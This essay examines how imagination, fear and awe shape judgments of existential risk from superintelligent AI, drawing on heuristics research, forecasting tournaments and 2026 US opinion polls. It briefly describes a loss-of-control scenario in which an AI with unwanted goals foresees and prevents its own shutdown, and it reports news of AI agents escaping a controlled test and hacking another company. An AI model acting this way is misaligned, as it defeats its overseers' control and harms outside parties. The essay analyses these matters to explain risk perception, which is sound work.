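# How imagination, fear and awe shape judgments of the risk from superintelligent AI

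## Judging a risk that has never happened

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built one, but some AI researchers consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Others think the worry is misplaced. How people arrive at either view is a question about risk perception, which is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, as opposed to the measured risk.

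For most hazards, psychologists can compare people's estimates of the risk with records of the harm. For example, they can ask how many people tornadoes kill each year and check the answers against death records. No such records exist for superintelligence. People judging its risk have arguments to go on, but they also draw on what they can picture and what they feel. Three responses matter most here: difficulty imagining the harm, fear of it, and awe at a machine that might exceed human understanding. People disagree about whether these responses make estimates of the risk more or less accurate, and the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows the right estimate.

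Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm online in September 2026 when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss their "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The researchers disagree widely, with answers to one survey question ranging from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

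### How a superintelligent system might do harm

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he attached a condition, which was that the machine had to stay controllable. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023), an unreviewed paper, the psychologist David Mandel explains that the design step matters because a system that can read and alter its own code could improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself again, and quickly surpass human ability. Some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, but that alone does not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

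Most accounts of the danger involve either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system's skill to cause harm, for instance by having it design a pathogen or write malware. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals they did not want. Operators can switch off a weak system with unwanted goals, but a system that outthinks them might foresee this and prevent it.

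The routes to an AI catastrophe overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They separated the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks from "dangerous capabilities", which could do damage through misuse, unwanted goals or accident, but they concede that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. So two people who give the same probability for "an AI catastrophe" may have quite different events in mind.

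### Probability, severity, worry and priority

Surveys and arguments often fail to separate four distinct responses to a risk. Judged probability is how likely a person thinks the harm is, and judged severity is how bad she thinks it would be. Felt worry is how much the prospect troubles her. Priority for action is how high she would rank the problem among those that governments or companies should work on.

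Joan, an invented respondent who runs a garden centre, puts the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2%. She can think of nothing worse, but she hardly ever thinks about it and loses far more sleep over her son's debts. Yet she wants the government to fund a lot more safety research, because she believes it is cheap and that companies will spend too little on it. Then she watches a documentary about killer machines and is so worried that she sleeps badly for a week. She still puts the probability at 2%, because she had already heard everything in the film. A month later an engineer persuades her that the research is useless. She now gives it much lower priority, but her probability estimate, her level of worry and her view of how bad extinction would be stay the same.

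A pollster who asked Joan only "How concerned are you about AI?" would get an answer that could reflect any of the four.

Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk-management standard that advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood. For Joan, a 2% chance of losing roughly 8 billion people comes to 160 million expected deaths. But this ranking doesn't show which actions would reduce the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that an official can learn little from a forecast about whether a given policy would change the odds. However large the danger, a research programme saves lives only if it lowers the odds. Cutting Joan's 2% to 1.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation.

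Severity ratings also need careful reading because their labels vary so much. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study used "catastrophic" for harm starting at, for example, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Either would be a historic disaster but fall far short of extinction, so reading the experts' probabilities of catastrophe as p(doom) would be badly misleading.

### Three mental shortcuts

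In psychology, a heuristic is a shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Three heuristics come up often in research on risk.

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, a traveller may think flying is more dangerous than she did before, though the accident rate has barely changed.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the simulation heuristic, a relative of availability in which a person judges how likely something is by how easily she can picture it happening. A father can easily picture a toddler slipping into a garden pond. Slow poisoning from old lead paint is much harder to picture, and he may judge it less likely for that reason alone. Unlike availability, which draws on memory, simulation can work on events that have never occurred.

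The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether it feels good or bad. Someone who hates motorcycles tends to rate them as more dangerous and less useful than an enthusiast does, although danger and usefulness are separate matters.

All three often work. Common events, for example, usually do come to mind more easily than rare ones. Calling a particular judgment distorted requires some idea of what the undistorted judgment would have been, and that is hard to get for superintelligence.

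### Why waiting will not settle it

A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred different days can count the wet ones. If about thirty were wet, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened, and survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 10%, another gives it 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the outcome favours the second forecast by a factor of only about 1.1.

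One can sometimes estimate the chance of an unseen event from smaller events of the same kind. Astronomers do this for asteroids, using physics and the record of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nothing comparable exists for AI. People have proposed reasoning from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, but none of these helps much in judging whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent system. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that there are too few for a trend line, and that any trend would describe today's technology rather than the future technology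 people worry about.

A forecaster's record on other questions reveals little about how well she judges rare disasters, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. F is clearly better, but they calculate that to be 95% sure of F's score coming out ahead, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. These numbers assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation puts the figure at around a hundred thousand, which is still far too many to collect. Underestimates are easier to catch. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster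 who gives 0% to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has some reason to raise her numbers.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose reciprocal scoring, a way to get feedback within days. Two teams of forecasters with strong records each try to predict the other team's median forecast. They argue that if the rules prevent collusion and lazy guessing, the best strategy is to work out the most defensible answer and state it. But the method rewards agreement among careful people, who can share a mistake. Mandel similarly notes that experts and the public both rank AI high among threats to humanity, and that both groups may be right or both may be overestimating the risk.

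Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. The organiser of AI Impacts' large survey of AI researchers argues in the survey's *FAQ* that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that stated guesses from many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She grants that the numbers are rough. If people are going to act on guesses either way, even a partial means of telling better guesses from worse ones is worth having.

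### Four substitute tests

**Coherence** is agreement with the rules of probability. An event cannot be more probable than another event that must happen for it to occur. Extinction within a hundred years, for example, cannot be more likely than extinction ever, and extinction because humans failed to control AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. AI Impacts put versions of all three questions to AI researchers, and in 2022 the median answer was 10% for the control failure and 5% for AI advances in general. These medians don't show that any researcher was incoherent, because different people answered each question. People also like round numbers, so a slight difference between the groups could move a median from 5% to 10%. Testing coherence requires one person to answer both questions, and one event must really include the other. When one researcher gives a figure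 for the next decade, another names no period and a third assumes that governments do nothing, their numbers can differ without contradicting each other.

If a person's probability estimates are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong. But coherence proves very little about whether the estimates are right, because someone who answers 0% to every version of the question is coherent, and so is someone who answers 90%.

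Forecasters can be checked on related questions that do resolve. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what then happened, and specialists 24.6%. The specialists were also more worried about extinction, but the data do not support trusting them more on that question. Over all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk was close to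 zero. The four AI questions also depended largely on the pace of progress, so missing them was closer to one error than four. And a person can correctly predict fast progress but be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

Movement refers to whether an estimate changes by a sensible amount when relevant evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose Joan puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, then learns of an incident that she considers twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Her odds should double from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of about 9.5%. Staying at 5% or leaping to 60% would be inconsistent with her own judgment of the evidence.

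People disagree about what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate in the same tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, left both sides about where they began. They suspect that participants looked for confirmation because no result would ever embarrass them. That may be true, but someone who has already weighed an argument also has no reason to change their forecast on hearing it again. Large changes in forecasts are ambiguous too. Mandel found that after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% to 92% in under a year. We can't tell from the figures alone whether the forecasters learned something about the technology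 or machine intelligence simply became easier to bring to mind.

A better version of this test would ask both sides to name in advance the events that should change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding questions about such events. But researchers on a related project estimated that the answer to one of the most informative questions due to resolve by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

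An estimate should also be stable, meaning that it shouldn't change when only irrelevant things do, such as the wording of the question or the respondent's mood. Answers to a public survey run alongside the tournament were strikingly unstable. College graduates who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers first listed some rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median answer was 1 in 30 million. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own survey. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5, and researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who have not. The "1 in X" question also changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the difference.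 The result does show that many of these people had no settled number in mind. It doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth, and even a person who gave the same number in both formats might simply be unwilling to change it.

The test also depends on knowing which features are irrelevant. Wording is irrelevant if both versions mean the same thing. Mood is irrelevant when it comes from something unrelated, so a sad film should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Fear that comes from following the argument about superintelligence is much harder to classify. It could be inflating the estimate, or it could be how it feels to understand the argument.

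## What polls show about public worry

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who take seriously the idea that AI could destroy humanity ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters. Much of that range comes from how pollsters ask the question. Some polls measured fear and others measured people's estimates of the risk, and it helps to distinguish them before asking whether fear distorts those estimates.

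### The polls of autumn 2026

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In the poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing. The article also describes how OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, revealed over the summer that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at a rival company, Anthropic, publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that above 10% within a decade.

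Reuters and Ipsos asked about harm in general. On September 13–15, the research firm Public First, working for the news outlet Politico, had asked 2,064 adults about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one and 15% a very small one, while 7% saw no risk and 15% could not answer.

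Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, also reports that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing it. Some of Quinnipiac's 73% may therefore have been thinking of human misuse, so the figure can't be read as the share of Americans who fear losing control of a superintelligent system.

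Two polls followed in October. In the first, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos then polled 2,545 adults on October 9–13 about the risks of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, the lowest figure for any risk it lists. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make decisions without it (62%).

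### How the question changes the answer

Politico's poll shows this most clearly, because the same people answered on the same days. In that poll, 78% saw at least a very small risk that AI would destroy humanity, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% saw at least a significant risk, and 17% saw near-certainty. A journalist could truthfully put any of these four figures in a headline. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) used the 63% figure and summarised it as about two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", though more than half of those people had chosen a stronger answer.

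The word "concerned" is harder to interpret. Joan, the garden-centre owner, could truthfully say she is very concerned or not very concerned, depending on whether she took the question to be about how bad the outcome would be or how likely it is.

The verb also matters, because Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival and gave no date. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to appear in 2090, and expects humanity to defeat it, can be concerned about that. Similarly loose wording produced similarly high numbers in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in an August YouGov poll said AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Yet when YouGov asked that year how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", fewer than half were at least somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's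 73% is therefore poor evidence of a new peak in worry.

The phrase "high risk" in the ABC poll could refer to probability or to stakes. A surgeon might call an operation high-risk when one patient in twenty dies. By that standard, someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could choose "high risk" while thinking that humanity will almost certainly survive. Fewer people say that extinction is "likely", which is a stricter claim. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

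| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, in Interfax, September 13–15 | 63% |
| Significant risk or near-certainty that it will | Politico, in Interfax, September 13–15 | 37% |
| "High risk" of human extinction from AI's growth | ABC, in The Pulse of NH, October 9–13 | 33% |
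| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, in Jain, May 29–June 3 | 27% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | The Argument, in Jain, May 29–June 3 | 6% |

The polls also differ in their dates and samples, so wording may not explain every gap between the rows. More people gave no answer in Politico's poll, where 15% could not say how great the risk was, than in Quinnipiac's, where only 2% fell outside the four levels of concern. People may find it easier to report a feeling than to estimate a risk, or Politico may have made it easier to say "don't know". Either way, some of Quinnipiac's 73% may have had no view on how likely the harm was.

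### Likely extinction, low priority

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, before the summer's news. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, while 6% named AI among their two most important issues. 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

These percentages imply that about 810 people in the sample thought extinction likely, and that about 750 of them left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 60 or so, roughly 7% of the group, ranked AI in their top two. About 180 people in the whole sample did so, which leaves about 120 among those who did not think extinction likely, or between 5% and 6% of them. Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity therefore seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Because the published percentages are rounded,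 the 60 could be as few as 30 or as many as 90, so it isn't certain which group was more likely to rank AI in its top two.

The poll's title overstates the result by saying that these voters "don't care". A voter who ranks AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Someone may also believe extinction is likely but see nothing a politician could do about it, much as Joan lost interest in safety research once an engineer persuaded her it was useless. And people who had not considered the matter before the pollster raised it may have answered "likely" without much thought, in which case the survey itself partly created the puzzle.

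Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Their evidence is that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. That fits their explanation, but it concerns jobs, and people may reason differently about extinction. The danger may also seem theoretical because it is hard to picture. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, could "just see" self-driving trucks on his interstate, and his main concern was job losses. When he turned to machines killing people, he brought up the film *Terminator*.

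Voters give AI safety far more support when it doesn't have to compete with their other concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they could rate everything on the list that highly, and nearly as many did so for protecting workers. Quinnipiac's question about safety rules did mention a drawback, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, but many of these people would be happy to see AI develop more slowly. Respondents to The Argument's question faced a harder choice, because putting AI in their top two meant leaving out something else.

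### Two long series

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, then stayed nearly level at 51%, 50% and, in a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, 52%. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

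The overall share of adults who are "more concerned" has stayed level since 2023, but changes within age groups cancelled out. Over those three years, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The level total therefore doesn't mean that few people changed their minds.

Pew's question also covers everything from chatbots to job applications, so the answers are weak evidence of worry about extinction. Jobs probably account for some of the worry. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% in a single year. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts*, by Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, reports a rise over a longer period.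 Asked to choose between AI's potential to improve life and its significant risks, about 33% of respondents chose the risks in 2020 and 49% in 2026. The risks listed in the question were job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse.

YouGov has repeatedly asked adults how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In the first poll, on April 3, 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). That November, YouGov found 43% in a sample of 1,989. A survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 used the same wording and found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. During 2025, YouGov reported that concern had risen since March of that year.

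In March 2026 YouGov asked a slightly different question, about whether "a technology" would end the human race. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned. This is YouGov's latest overall figure here, but it doesn't strictly belong to the series, because respondents might have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

By September 2026, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These figures leave out moderates, so they can't be combined into a national total.

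In polls, people who are more familiar with AI are not consistently less worried about it, contrary to the common assumption that fear of AI comes from unfamiliarity. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious in general. In the late-2024 survey, concern was also higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than in the whole sample (36%).

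Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears shows the opposite pattern for a different harm. In April 2026, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid that it would damage the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026). The reversal may be due to the different harm or to the three years between the surveys, when AI tools spread well beyond early enthusiasts. Neither survey shows that using AI changes how people feel about it.

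### Did worry rise after the summer?

The hack and the September warnings may have changed minds, but Chapman's 2026 survey can't show whether they did. It put AI among the ten greatest American fears for the first time, but the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, and they did their fieldwork on April 7–21, months before the summer's news.

Comparing different polls can mislead in the other direction, by making worry appear to have fallen. On May 9–11, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast, and in October, after a summer of alarming news, AP-NORC's figure was 64%. But when YouGov (2026) asked a similar question on May 29–June 1, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said "too quickly", so the overall share must already have been below 71%. That drop of several points within three weeks probably came from small differences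 in wording or in who happened to answer.

The safest comparisons use one pollster and one wording. Reuters and Ipsos asked in both August and September whether AI was having a negative impact on society. The share saying so rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the series began in March. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, chance could easily produce a gap of nearly four points, so the increase may not be real. The hack took place in July, before both polls, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of the September warnings.

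Quinnipiac's comparison covers the whole period. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed from their March 30 survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). However, both repeated questions are about AI's effects in general. The hack gave people little reason to change their minds about whether AI helps them at work. It was much more relevant to whether humans can keep control of AI, and worry about that could have grown while answers about daily life stayed the same.

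There is only indirect evidence that concern about extinction rose between the two surveys. In September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives expressed concern about AI ending the human race. In March, 41% of the public had expressed concern about "a technology" doing so. If concern had not changed and people answered consistently, the March figure should have been at least as high as September's, because anyone who fears extinction from AI should also fear extinction from a technology. The lower March figure therefore suggests a rise. But people do not reliably answer consistently, and the word "AI" may bring to mind a threat that "a technology" does not.

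YouGov's weekly polling for The Economist also suggests an increase. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a YouGov survey from September 18–21, just after the warnings. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. Judging by the polls as a whole, some kinds of worry probably rose modestly. The polls show little sign of a broad turn against AI in those months, and most of the growth that pollsters have measured with confidence came earlier.

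### Evidence, news coverage or party cues

If worry about extinction did rise, one explanation is that people learned from the incident. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company are evidence about whether developers can control their systems, and a person who had thought this impossible ought to raise her estimate of the risk. If this explanation is right, worry should rise among people of all political views, and it should rise most about the harms that the incident illustrates. Majorities in every party told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. That result fits the explanation, but a single poll can't show that the hack persuaded them.

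News coverage could raise worry without anyone weighing the evidence. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. After weeks of such stories, an AI disaster comes to mind easily, and the availability heuristic would then make it seem more probable. If so, worry should fade when the coverage does. This may have happened before in YouGov's polling, where concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024 while AI systems kept improving. But the poll would show the same decline if careful people had become less worried because they had been told of a danger, then watched millions of people use chatbots without a catastrophe.

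Politicians may also be shaping Americans' views. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in September Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If politicians are shaping opinion, Democrats and Republicans should move apart, and on several questions they are now far apart. ABC found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. As recently as October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) survey of 2,519 adults had concluded that AI was not a polarised issue.

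The September quarrel can't have started the split, because in March 2026 Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans about technology ending humanity, by 46% to 37%. Republicans also don't follow the president closely on this subject. Steve Bannon, one of his allies, has called for federal action on AI. Gallup found that trust fell more among Republicans than in any other political group over the past year, from 41% to 35%, and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. CBS concluded that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship. The same share of Trump's voters and his opponent's, 17%, chose the most extreme answer on Politico's scale, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The rise in British worry, if it is real, also needs another explanation, because few Britons take their opinions from American parties.

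The steady figure for conservatives is the most puzzling result. The warnings may not have reached or convinced them, or the hack and the headlines may have raised their concern while Trump's dismissals lowered it by about the same amount. Polls that use a new sample each time can't distinguish between these possibilities. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show who changed and when, and randomised experiments can test whether a particular message changes minds.

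## Why harms from superintelligence are hard to imagine

Almost everyone has only fiction, such as *Terminator*, to draw on when picturing machines that kill people. To picture a superintelligent system causing a catastrophe, people have to imagine an opponent smarter than they are, abilities that might grow faster than intuition can follow, and a loss too large to grasp emotionally.

### No past case to recall

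People who judge risks from memory rely on the cases they have heard about. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely matched how much space two newspapers gave to each cause of death.

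Yudkowsky argues that people tend to dismiss events that have never happened because those events get no coverage. His main evidence comes from floods. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. A researcher who studied them in 1962 suggested that they could not conceive of a flood worse than those they had lived through, so they prepared only for losses as large as those from the worst recent flood. Dams and levees stopped the small floods, which made people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare flood that got through then did so much damage that average yearly losses went up.

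Yudkowsky concludes that most people treat small hazards as an upper limit instead of reasoning from them to the possibility of large ones. Since humanity has never gone extinct, he says, people may underestimate the risk of extinction. The closest precedent may be the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 75,000 years ago, which nobody remembers because it happened long before writing. On one disputed reading of the genetic evidence, it left only a few thousand people alive.

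If he is right, minor AI incidents could be falsely reassuring. The agents that escaped a test in the summer of 2026 hacked a company, and the company survived. Someone who thinks like the flood-plain residents would prepare for more hacks of about that size.

Over a quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll still called extinction from AI likely despite the lack of a precedent, although more might have done so if there had been one. The absence of past disasters is also sometimes good evidence of safety. Humans have lived alongside asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that these seldom wipe out a species like ours. But no superintelligent machine existed during that time, so our survival is little evidence that AI is safe.

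### An opponent nobody can predict in detail

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain that she will lose, but she can't say how. If she could predict every move the grandmaster would make, she could play just as well herself. So it can be reasonable to be confident about an outcome without knowing how it will happen.

This causes trouble when someone asks how a superintelligent system would defeat humanity. Suppose Joan, the garden-centre owner, tries to answer. She can only come up with plans she understands, such as shutting down the power grid, and she can usually think of a defence against those. She then feels that the danger has gone away, but she has only found defences against her own plans, and a more capable opponent might have a better one.

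The chess comparison also assumes knowledge that nobody has about superintelligence. The beginner knows the rules, and she knows that the grandmaster has beaten thousands of people like her. Skill also can't make up for every disadvantage. A grandmaster who has only her king left cannot win. The difficulty of predicting a very clever machine's moves doesn't settle how much power it could gain over people who control its electricity. If Joan can't think of a winning plan, that is a poor reason to feel safe, but it also isn't a reason to think that one exists.

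### Growth that outruns intuition

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how much something will grow when it keeps multiplying by the same factor. Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher in January and 2,000 in July. Someone who expects another 1,000 every six months would forecast 11,000 copies after five years. If the number instead doubles every six months, it will reach 1,024,000. After one year, her forecast would be 3,000 and the actual number 4,000, so if she checked then, she might decide that she was nearly right.

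Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently worked out the first few steps and then adjusted much too little for the rest. The error is similar to the one people make with exponential growth, although here the multiplier changes at each step.

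In the classic experiments on exponential growth, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers or a graph that was rising exponentially and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them first did not help, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

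Someone with this bias might accept that an AI system could improve itself and still picture it improving slowly enough for governments to react. The researchers in these experiments knew the right answer because they chose the series, but nobody knows what curve AI will follow. Growth that starts out exponential usually slows when something runs short, which for AI could be chips, electricity or good research ideas. If that happens, a person who underestimates exponential growth might turn out to be right by accident. The bias also affects judgments of how soon a dangerous system might arrive more than judgments of whether it would do harm.

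### A loss too large to feel

In the early 1990s, researchers told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to prevent it. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another read 20,000 and another 200,000. Yudkowsky reports that their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The last group would pay 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

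Psychologists call this scope neglect. According to Yudkowsky, the most widely accepted explanation comes from Kahneman and his colleagues. They suggest that readers picture a single exhausted bird soaked in black oil, and that their feelings about this picture determine how much they pay. The picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. Other researchers think people pay for the warm glow of doing good, or that they have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever the question. If either account is right, the similar payments don't show that people failed to feel the difference between the numbers. Each group also saw only one number, so nobody in the study compared them.

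Scope neglect also appears when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Another study varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect.

Some of this evidence suggests that feelings about deaths follow a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If so, going from 800 million deaths to 8 billion would add no more feeling than going from 8 to 80. Yudkowsky suspects that extinction also changes how people think. The largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions. He says that when people who would never hurt a child consider far larger numbers, they start to wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.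 He offers this as an observation, without citing an experiment.

Scope neglect concerns how much people value preventing a harm, and the bird study did not ask how likely the deaths were. Scope neglect is therefore no reason to expect people to give low estimates of the probability of extinction. It could help explain why people worry about extinction less, and give it lower priority, than their estimates would suggest. This seems to be the case for voters who think extinction is likely but do not list AI among their top two issues.

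### From "hard to picture" to "unlikely"

Under the simulation heuristic, people judge an event improbable when they find it hard to picture. If they do this with superintelligence, the other obstacles to imagining its harms would also make those harms seem less likely. Several experiments support the other side of the heuristic, that picturing an event makes it seem more likely. During the 1976 presidential campaign, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning became more inclined to predict that he would, and people who imagined Gerald Ford winning became more inclined to predict a Ford victory. In another experiment, people who imagined being arrested for a crime became readier to believe that it could happen to them.

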